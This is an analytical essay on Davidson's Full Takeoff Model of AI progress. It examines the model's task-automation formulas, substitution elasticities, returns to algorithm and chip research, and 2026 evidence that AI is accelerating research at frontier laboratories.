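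Spending might stay above Davidson's path for a while even if growth slows sharply. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* cites a UBS forecast that growth in the big cloud companies' capital spending will drop to 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028. Growth of 25 percent a year doubles spending about every three years, which is the pace in Davidson's model. If spending grows by 70 percent in 2026 and then follows the UBS forecast, it will be 2.25 times as high in 2028 as in 2025, compared with a doubling in the model. Spending would be clearly below what Davidson assumed only if it fell or grew by as little as 6 percent a year for several years.

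The local votes against data centres in the United States in November 2026 test a different assumption, that chip supply limits growth once investors are willing to pay. Developers can build elsewhere, so the direct effect on the world's compute may be small, though finding new sites and power takes time. Such votes are also a reaction to the spending boom, and Davidson's model leaves out this effect: in it, more capable AI attracts more money without increasing opposition.

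## How much output rises when part of the work is automated

The model's estimate of how much AI shortens takeoff depends on a rule for how much output rises when machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest.

The rule comes from growth economists' task models. Davidson's version most resembles one by Robin Hanson and also draws on the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In that model, AI can help make both goods and ideas (Jones 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*). The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* likewise uses the same type of formula for goods and services, chip research and algorithm research. "Output" can therefore mean either GDP or the amount of research done in a year.

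### The simple version

Leaving out equipment, the simplest formula is

output = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is human labour, C is AI labour and f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over. (A constant that makes little difference is missing.) When f is 0, output depends only on people, and when f is 1, only on AI. When f is 0.2, doubling the number of people raises output by 74 percent, and doubling the amount of AI labour raises it by 15 percent.

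This version puts no upper limit on output. If AI does a fifth of the tasks and supplies a million times as much labour as people do, output is about 16 times what people would produce alone. The lack of a limit is hard to believe, because a laboratory whose AI wrote every email and report instantly would still have to wait for someone to design the experiments.

### Adding bottlenecks

The Full Takeoff Model therefore uses a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

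output = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of work done on a task relative to the amount before automation, so output starts at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If ρ is 1, the tasks are interchangeable and only the total matters. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the simple version. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcest tasks limit output, and at minus infinity output equals the amount of work on the scarcest task.

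Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which gives

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/√x)²

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is 0.67 here. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use only about 7 percent more of it, so they spend less on it.

### The smallest and largest gains

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the other half, where each task now gets twice as much human work. AI must at least keep up with people on its own tasks, because otherwise it would not have automated them. So x is at least 2 everywhere, and output at least doubles. For any share f,

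minimum gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Output rises further if more copies of the AI work on the automated tasks. With unlimited copies, 1/√x falls to zero for AI's half of the tasks. For the human half it is 1/√2, or 0.71. The average over all tasks is then 0.354, and output is 1 ÷ 0.354², or 8. In general,

maximum gain = ((1 − f) × (1 ÷ (1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3, so the maximum gain is 1 ÷ (1 − f)³. Davidson gives rounded versions of both limits for three levels of automation. The middle column below adds a case in which AI does 100 times as much work on each of its tasks as people used to.

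| Share of tasks automated | AI only keeps up with people | AI does 100 times the original work | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.85 times | 1.95 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 6.1 times | 8 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 25 times | 64 times |

At the start of takeoff, when AI can do 20 percent of tasks, no number of AI copies can double output. A hundredfold increase in work on the automated tasks brings output close to its ceiling, and after that output can't rise much unless more tasks are automated. The ceiling passes 10 times the original output at 54 percent automation and reaches 1,000 times at 90 percent, so most of AI's potential help to research comes late in takeoff. The Full Takeoff Model has lower ceilings because it reserves some tasks for equipment or, in algorithm research, for computing experiments.

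### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | σ | Ceiling at 20 percent | Ceiling at 50 percent | Ceiling at 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 3.1 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.5 (Davidson) | 0.67 | 1.95 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| −2.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| minus infinity | 0 | 1.25 times | 2 times | 4 times |

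Davidson chose −0.5 after looking at evidence he describes as only weakly relevant. More recent work by economists points to stronger bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a similar task model to study American growth since 1950. It calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and sets σ at 0.3, which corresponds to the fourth row of the table.

Jones and Tonetti draw partly on the large literature on how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A review of many studies supports an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because when machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the same tasks and also give them new tasks. This makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are. If so, Davidson's 0.67 is near the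 top of the plausible range.

They also point to computers' share of total income, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. A negative ρ predicts a falling share, but it is hard to tell from the fall how negative ρ is. If the amount of computing had grown 100 times as fast as output since 2000 and computers had kept the same tasks, even a ρ of −0.5 would have cut their share to about 0.4 percent. Computers have taken on many new tasks in that time, which supports their share and hides the effect of ρ.

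None of this evidence comes from research laboratories, and most of it reflects gradual changes in prices. AI labour could grow a thousandfold within a few years, which might expose bottlenecks that smaller changes did not, or might lead firms to redesign their work to use more AI labour. The evidence favours a ρ below −0.5 for the wider economy, but the value for AI research is still mostly a guess.

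The choice of σ matters less at the start of takeoff than near its end. With 20 percent of the work automated, output can rise to at most 1.95 times its original level under Davidson's value and 1.4 times under Jones and Tonetti's. With 90 percent automated, the limits are 1,000 times and 27 times.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. This fits the way the ceilings rise steeply at high levels of automation, whichever value of ρ is used.

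Growth can become very fast despite strong bottlenecks, because the bottlenecks disappear once AI can do every task. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures with σ at 0.3. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, and people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

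*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links. But when automation happens also matters a great deal. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation sooner than Jones does.

### When tasks depend on each other

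*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) is one of several recent papers on automation within jobs and firms. It builds on a theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. That one failure was enough to destroy the shuttle, even though the other parts worked (The Scaffold, *The work that remains*). In the theory, a product's quality is the quality of all its parts multiplied together. Ten parts that are each 90 percent reliable make a product that works only 35 percent of the time. Perfecting nine of them raises this to 90 percent, and any further gain has to come from improving the tenth.

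The theory gives no value for ρ. Its simple version uses multiplication, which corresponds to ρ = 0, and the ceiling in this example exists only because a part can't be better than perfect. Gans and Goldfarb's result about adoption is more relevant. They find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even when the machines improve smoothly. Actual automation could therefore arrive in larger steps than in Davidson's model.

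*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps, where AI can take over several neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm might let AI gather figures, write a report and format it, with a person checking only the end result. The firm might then give AI a middle step that a person would do better, because the effort of handing the work to a person and back would outweigh the gain in quality. A formula that assigns each task separately leaves out the effort of these handoffs.

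Yet when the June version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* adds up many such firms, it again gets a CES formula. This supports Davidson's choice of formula but not his value for ρ, since the paper assumes that ρ is negative instead of measuring it. The formula's parameters also depend on how firms organise their work, so a ρ estimated from today's firms may not fit firms that have reorganised around AI.

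### When people don't move

Both of Davidson's limits assume that people move to the remaining tasks immediately and do them as well as the people already there. In the model, nobody is unemployed until AI has automated everything, which Davidson concedes is unrealistic.

This assumption affects the maximum gain in output. With ρ at −0.5, the maximum gain is 1 ÷ (1 − f) from moving people, multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − f)² from unlimited AI labour. If nobody moves, the maximum gain is only 1 ÷ (1 − f)².

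| Share of tasks automated | Gain if everyone moves | Gain if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 to 1.95 times | 1 to 1.6 times |
| 50 percent | 2 to 8 times | 1 to 4 times |
| 75 percent | 4 to 64 times | 1 to 16 times |

If AI only matches the people it replaces and they find nothing else to do, output doesn't rise. In an intermediate case, if AI takes over half of the tasks and the displaced people are half as productive in their new work, the ceiling is 6 instead of 8.

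Jones and Tonetti leave out the gain from moving people when they ask what infinitely productive machines would do for GDP. Their formula is

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of income that the automated tasks earn. Software earns about 2 percent of American GDP, so with σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is less than 20 percent. With Davidson's σ, the same calculation for cognitive work gives a gain of 125 percent.

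How quickly people can move to other work depends on whether AI automates parts of jobs or whole jobs. A programmer whose AI writes the routine code can immediately spend more time on design. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, this kind of shift can raise workers' income because time spent on the remaining tasks becomes more valuable. A truck driver replaced by a self-driving truck, by contrast, has to find another occupation. Davidson expects AI research to be more like the programmer's case. Because AI shortens takeoff mainly by speeding up research, he doubts that slow reassignment would change the length of takeoff by much.

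That is reasonable for the early part of takeoff. It becomes less convincing once AI can do 75 percent of research tasks, because someone hired to write code may be poor at choosing which experiments to run. The problem is more serious for forecasts of GDP. Anthropic's task-based scenario model of the economy up to 2030 includes unemployment and movement between jobs, which Davidson's model leaves out.

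### Comparing the model with past automation

The formulas give the total gain from automation, not how fast it arrives. They are therefore consistent with the fact that machines have taken over most of what people did before the Industrial Revolution without causing explosive growth. Automating 90 percent of tasks raises output at least 10-fold and, with ρ at −0.5, at most 1,000-fold. That is continuous growth of 0.8 to 2.3 percent a year if spread over 300 years, or 23 to 69 percent a year if spread over ten. American productivity growth since 1950, which Jones and Tonetti put at 1.2 percent a year for private business, falls within the 300-year range.

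Jones and Tonetti's history also supports the idea that automating new tasks matters more than improving the machines that do already automated ones. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. However, this estimate depends on a shaky measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half the measured rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

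Like Davidson, they keep the list of tasks fixed. In a model with weak links, adding a new essential task can lower output because it adds another possible bottleneck. They therefore count inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

Davidson suggests accounting for new work by adjusting ρ, making it more negative if the economy keeps creating important tasks that AI can't do, and closer to zero if AI makes possible new kinds of work that it can do itself. With this adjustment, ρ no longer describes only how well one task can substitute for another, so measuring an elasticity in factories isn't enough to determine its value.

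## Automating AI software research

Automation matters most in research on algorithms, because the results make the next round of research easier. In the Full Takeoff Model this happens through two loops:

- Better algorithms add effective compute to the largest training run. The resulting AI can do more research tasks, which raises research output and improves algorithms again.
- Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI. More copies then work on each task that AI has already taken over, which also raises research output.

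Both loops act quickly because a better algorithm can run on existing chips, while a better chip design has to be manufactured first. In the model, the share of the world's compute used to run AI for algorithm research also rises rapidly after wake-up, to about 10 percent.

### When AI's contribution overtakes hiring

In the simple formula without bottlenecks, research input is L^(1−f) × C^f, so its growth rate is

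growth of research input = (1 − f) × growth of human labour + f × growth of AI labour

Davidson assumes that effective compute grows by roughly 100 percent a year, so if AI performs a fraction f of research tasks, it adds f × 100 percent a year to the growth of research input. Human input grows at 25 percent a year after wake-up, so AI's contribution overtakes it when f reaches 0.25.

This comparison leaves out the fact that people's own contribution shrinks to (1 − f) × 25 percent as AI takes over tasks, which would lower the crossover to 20 percent. It also leaves out bottlenecks, which raise the crossover because extra AI labour on a few tasks soon stops helping. Davidson's overall guess is about 35 percent.

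Human input has since grown much faster than Davidson assumed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that research staff at the leading laboratories is growing at a continuous rate of 86 percent a year. Effective compute has also grown faster, by a factor of 12 a year in the 2025 re-run of the model, which is a continuous rate of 248 percent. With these figures, Davidson's first calculation gives 35 percent instead of 25.

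Davidson assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which is plausible for software research. Nearly all of it happens on computers, programs can score many of the results, and the people building AI know this work better than any other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that use of coding agents grew faster among the company's researchers in 2026 than in its other teams. But high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, so research may be hard to automate fully even if automating part of it is easy.

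If research is easier to automate, AI may already be doing much of it when takeoff begins, and growth is faster from the start. Allowing for this possibility shortens the median takeoff in Davidson's simulations from about four years to about three.

### What a doubling of research buys

The strength of the loops depends on the returns to research, r. When cumulative research on algorithms doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times.

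Davidson estimated r from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, halved every 16 months, which is a continuous growth in efficiency of 52 percent a year. Spending on computer-vision research grew by about 20 percent a year, so

r = 52 ÷ 20 ≈ 2.5

He then halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who had assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be about half as fast as on image recognition. Researchers on an established benchmark find out quickly whether an idea works, and they may choose to measure the areas where progress is fastest. But some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which image recognition would not show. Keeping r at 2.5 would bring AGI about three years earlier. The simulations draw r at random from a range of 0.8 to 5.

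The spending figure is the weaker of the calculation's two inputs. Estimates of spending growth in AI research ran as high as 42 percent a year, which would give an r of 1.2, or 0.6 after halving. Davidson concedes that he would probably have chosen a lower r if he had used that figure, although fields with faster-growing budgets may also have progressed faster.

Newer data fit Davidson's r of 1.25 fairly well. If research effort grows at a continuously compounded rate of 86 percent a year, an r of 1.25 means that efficiency grows at 107 percent, or 2.9-fold a year, close to the threefold growth used in the 2025 re-run. Davidson's forecast of 1.36-fold may therefore have been too low mainly because he underestimated how fast laboratories would hire. The match is loose, since staff at a few leading companies have probably grown faster than the field as a whole.

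### Speeding up on fixed hardware

Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on how efficiently chips can run them. Suppose a fixed set of chips runs 1,000 AGIs, which take a year to double the total research ever done. If r is 1.25, that doubling raises efficiency by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.38, so the same chips can then run about 2,380 AGIs.

Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, because the total is now twice as large. But there are 2.38 times as many researchers, so it takes

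2 ÷ 2.38 = 0.84 years

Each doubling of research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because the number of researchers grows faster than the work required, and slows down when r is below 1.

| r | AGIs after one doubling of research | Time for the second doubling | Time for the fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,740 | 1.15 years | 1.52 years |
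| 1 | 2,000 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.25 | 2,380 | 0.84 years | 0.59 years |
| 2.5 | 5,660 | 0.35 years | 0.04 years |

Davidson calls the slowing case a fizzle and the accelerating case a software singularity, which later writers mostly call a software intelligence explosion. Mathematically, an r of 1.25 produces infinitely many doublings within 6.3 years, but in practice r would fall as researchers ran out of good ideas, and progress would eventually slow.

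When r is above 1, each doubling may be only slightly faster than the last, so the change need not be abrupt. Progress continues even when r is below 1, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, but allowing for this makes little difference to the condition. Duplication also slowed progress in the historical data, so the measured r already includes its effect.

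### The first doubling after AGI

The condition shows whether progress accelerates, but how fast progress starts depends on how many AGIs there are and how much work remains. Davidson guesses that 20,000 good researchers were working on algorithms when he wrote and that efficiency doubled every two years, so one doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that diminishing returns raise this 100-fold, to 4 million, by the time AGI arrives. Research growing at 23 percent a year for 20 years would produce the factor of 100.

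For the supply of researchers, he takes an AGI trained with 10³² effective FLOP over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds. That requires chips performing 10²⁵ effective FLOP/s. If a tenth of them run AGIs on research, and each AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, there are 100 million AGIs. So:

4 million researcher-years ÷ 100 million researchers = 0.04 years

The first doubling would then take about 15 days, though Davidson gives a rounder figure of about a month. Assuming a training requirement of 10³² FLOP is cautious here, because if AGI takes less compute to train, fewer chips are available to run copies of it. With his median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives a trillion AGIs and a first doubling in about two minutes.

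No laboratory could train and test a new model in two minutes. Davidson warns against trusting the exact numbers and notes that experiments would become a bottleneck at such speeds. The calculation still shows that a shortage of researchers would no longer be the main limit on progress.

### Whether experiments hold research back

A researcher with an idea for a better algorithm usually has to train a model to test it. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips for experiments stays the same, researchers will wait longer to run their experiments. The Full Takeoff Model accounts for this by reserving a fixed share of research tasks for experiments. How much the wait slows research depends on how well more or better thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing more carefully which ideas to test.

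Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labor, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are good substitutes and σ is high.

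The estimate of σ depended on how experiments were counted. Counting raw compute gave 2.58, which means labour and compute substitute easily for each other. Counting how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

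Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the first estimate were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed it, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero.

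The two values lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, progress on fixed hardware accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in Davidson's calculation. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this condition implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

A σ of exactly 1 gives a less extreme result. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used this value for scientists and compute. Research input is then

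compute^γ × labour^(1−γ)

where γ is the weight of experiments. On fixed hardware only labour grows, so progress accelerates when r × (1 − γ) is above 1. If experiments and labour matter equally, r has to be above 2. At Davidson's 1.25, progress accelerates only if the weight of experiments is below 20 percent.

Small experiments could ease the compute bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of the full size predicts the result at full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this gain as a constant, which leaves their conditions unchanged. If AI became steadily better at learning from small tests, compute would limit research less over time. But some of the most valuable improvements so far have helped large runs much more than small ones, and those are the hardest to find with small tests.

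### Estimates of r since 2023

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for several kinds of AI. Tadepalli compares these results with a new estimate, a computer-vision estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

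| Estimate | Area | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several areas | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

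Davidson's 1.25 is near the middle of these estimates, and most of the ranges include values above and below 1. If experiments mattered as much as labour, an accelerating loop would need a value of 2, and none of the central estimates is that high. Ho and Whitfill warn that the available measures of research input and output are very imperfect, so even the ranges may be too narrow.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, also separates the two loops. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, the returns to both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to be spread over more and more tasks.

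For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of algorithmic progress into a continuous rate of 92 percent a year and divides by growth in research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The rate of progress is very uncertain, with the four estimates running from 9 to 117 percent a year, which would give returns of 0.1 to 1.4. Epoch AI's best guess that training efficiency grows tenfold a year would give returns of 2.7. However, Tadepalli prefers to measure the compute needed to run models, because that determines how many AI researchers the chips can support.

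Returns to capability are higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli infers them from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

That seems too fast. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so the share of research that needs people would have shrunk about 12-fold a year. If people were needed for half of the work in late 2025, they would be needed for only 4 percent a year later. OpenAI's measurements from 2026 show much more human involvement. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Horizons are based on tasks that AI completes half the time in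 a test, which is a much lower standard than automating them.

In Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of random draws. Tadepalli notes that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only reflect the spread of published estimates. Leaving experiment compute out of the model makes an explosion look easier, while leaving out AI with better research judgement than any person makes it look harder. The return on efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

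### What laboratories measured in 2026

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, an evaluation group, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

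METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

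If progress has really doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Training compute provides part of the progress and has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If the two normally contribute equally, the figure is 3, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, partly because some of the speed-up may not come from AI.
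2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's estimate for late 2026 is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This only weakly supports the tenfold figure, because people judge their own productivity poorly. METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May, when it found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Cotra also stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain.

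The labour needed to speed up algorithmic progress depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. With Davidson's σ of 0.67 and equal weights, tripling the pace of progress would take 42 times as much labour. At 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace. If METR's estimate is right and AI is the main cause, the near-zero σ in Whitfill and Wu's second version is therefore unlikely. It remains uncertain whether experiment compute also grew faster than before, which would have helped researchers independently of AI labour.

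OpenAI's figures show the same difficulty. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI says the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, and it expects compute to become a more important limit as other limits ease.

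Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but cautions that this overstates the productivity gain.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this help to a faster release schedule.

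Neither point shows that the laboratory's progress has sped up. Each improvement takes more research than the last, so steady progress requires ever more research effort, and AI may have supplied some of the effort that would otherwise have had to come from new staff. A company can also release models more often without progressing faster if each release is a smaller improvement.

Together, these results make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they don't show that the pace of AI research in general has doubled. They also can't show whether r exceeds 1, because a powerful new tool raises the pace of research once, whatever the value of r. Evidence for an accelerating loop would be a speed-up that kept growing while compute for training and experiments grew no faster than before.

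### Share of tasks or speed-up

Davidson's model depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, but no laboratory reports that share in a form the model can use. Anthropic came closest when its staff divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by working time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli could not use the result because Anthropic published only totals.

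Even with a complete list of tasks, weighting them by current working hours can understate automation. When AI takes over a task, people stop spending time on it, so its weight falls towards zero. The measured share could then stay low while AI did more and more. Counting agents' hours can instead overstate automation. At OpenAI, agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 days worked, or 76 percent, but this doesn't mean they could do 76 percent of the research.

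Measuring a speed-up in progress captures the effect of automation without needing the weights, but other things can also cause a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning arrived at roughly the same time, so a change in training methods can look much like an effect of automation.

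A speed-up in research labour can be converted only roughly into a share of tasks automated, and vice versa. In Davidson's task formula with ρ at −0.5, a tenfold speed-up could mean that AI had automated anywhere from 54 percent of tasks, if unlimited copies were available, to 90 percent, if AI only matched the people it replaced. For a fourfold speed-up, the range is 37 to 75 percent. Neither range fits Anthropic well, because the gains there came mainly from AI assisting researchers. Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

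The speed-up in research is a better measure of how fast takeoff is going than the share of research work AI has automated, because the length of takeoff depends on the speed-up. A laboratory could hand most of its coding to AI and still speed up little if experiments held it back. The share is more useful for judging how much faster research could still become, because it shows how much work only people can do.

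## Automating chip research and the wider economy

The Full Takeoff Model has two slower feedback loops alongside the one in software research. In the first, AI does part of the work of improving chips, so a dollar buys more FLOP, and the same budget trains a more capable AI and runs more copies of it. In the second, AI raises world output, which increases spending on chips and training runs.

### The returns to chip research

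The model measures returns to chip research in the same way as returns to algorithm research, dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending. The records for chips are longer and more reliable:

| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2008 | 8.5 percent a year | 61 percent a year | 7.1 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 5.4 percent | 23 percent | 4.3 |
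| 2006 to 2022, graphics chips only | 5.4 percent | 28 percent | 5.2 |

Davidson uses an r of about 5, close to the figure for graphics chips, which train most AI. Doubling all the chip research ever done would then double FLOP per dollar five times, a 32-fold gain. The same doubling of algorithm research, with an r of 1.25, gives a 2.4-fold gain. But spending on chip research had been growing only 4 or 5 percent a year, compared with about 20 percent for algorithm research.

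### Why new spending takes years to show

In the model, annual spending on chip research grows at 17 percent a year after wake-up, a guess based on loosely similar cases. American civilian research spending grew at that rate between 1950 and 1966. From 2016 to 2021, research budgets grew at 19 percent a year at Nvidia and 17 percent at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. If cumulative research grew at 17 percent, FLOP per dollar would grow at 85 percent and double every ten months.

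Cumulative research responds much more slowly than annual spending, because decades of earlier work make up most of the total. Suppose the world spends 1 unit a year and spending has long grown at 5 percent. The total so far is then 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 units. If growth in annual spending jumps to 17 percent, then after t years

total = 20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) ÷ 0.17

and dividing that year's spending, e^(0.17t), by the total gives the growth rate of cumulative research.

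| Years after the jump | Annual spending | Growth of cumulative research | FLOP per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 percent | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.4 percent | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11.8 percent | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 30 | 15.7 percent | 0.9 years |

In this calculation, growth of cumulative research passes 10 percent after a little over seven years. Davidson estimates about eight. His best-guess takeoff lasts only five years, so even if an earlier wake-up gives the extra human spending a head start, much of its effect comes after AI can already do everything.

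He thinks this part of the forecast may be too slow, because companies might raise their research budgets sharply in a single year. For example, if annual spending doubled overnight to 2 units, against a cumulative total of 20, cumulative research would immediately grow at 10 percent a year. But he is unsure whether the industry could use that much money well, since it takes time to train chip engineers.

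### When AI does the research

AI labour can raise annual research much faster than hiring can. In the model, physical equipment, such as machines that test new materials, accounts for 30 percent of chip research, and people and AI account for the other 70 percent. If effective compute grows at Davidson's round figure of 100 percent a year, and AI does a share f of the cognitive tasks, AI adds 0.7 × f × 100 percent to the growth of research input. That exceeds the 17 percent from human investment once f reaches about 25 percent, which is roughly the threshold for software before allowing for bottlenecks.

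Once AI does all the cognitive work, progress accelerates if r multiplied by the cognitive share is above 1. Here the product is 5 × 0.7, or 3.5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reach a similar answer in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They attribute 60 percent of progress to cognitive labour, which lowers r from 5 to 3. They then double it because better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained, and reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will be gone. They put the chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for software and 75 percent for the two together. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

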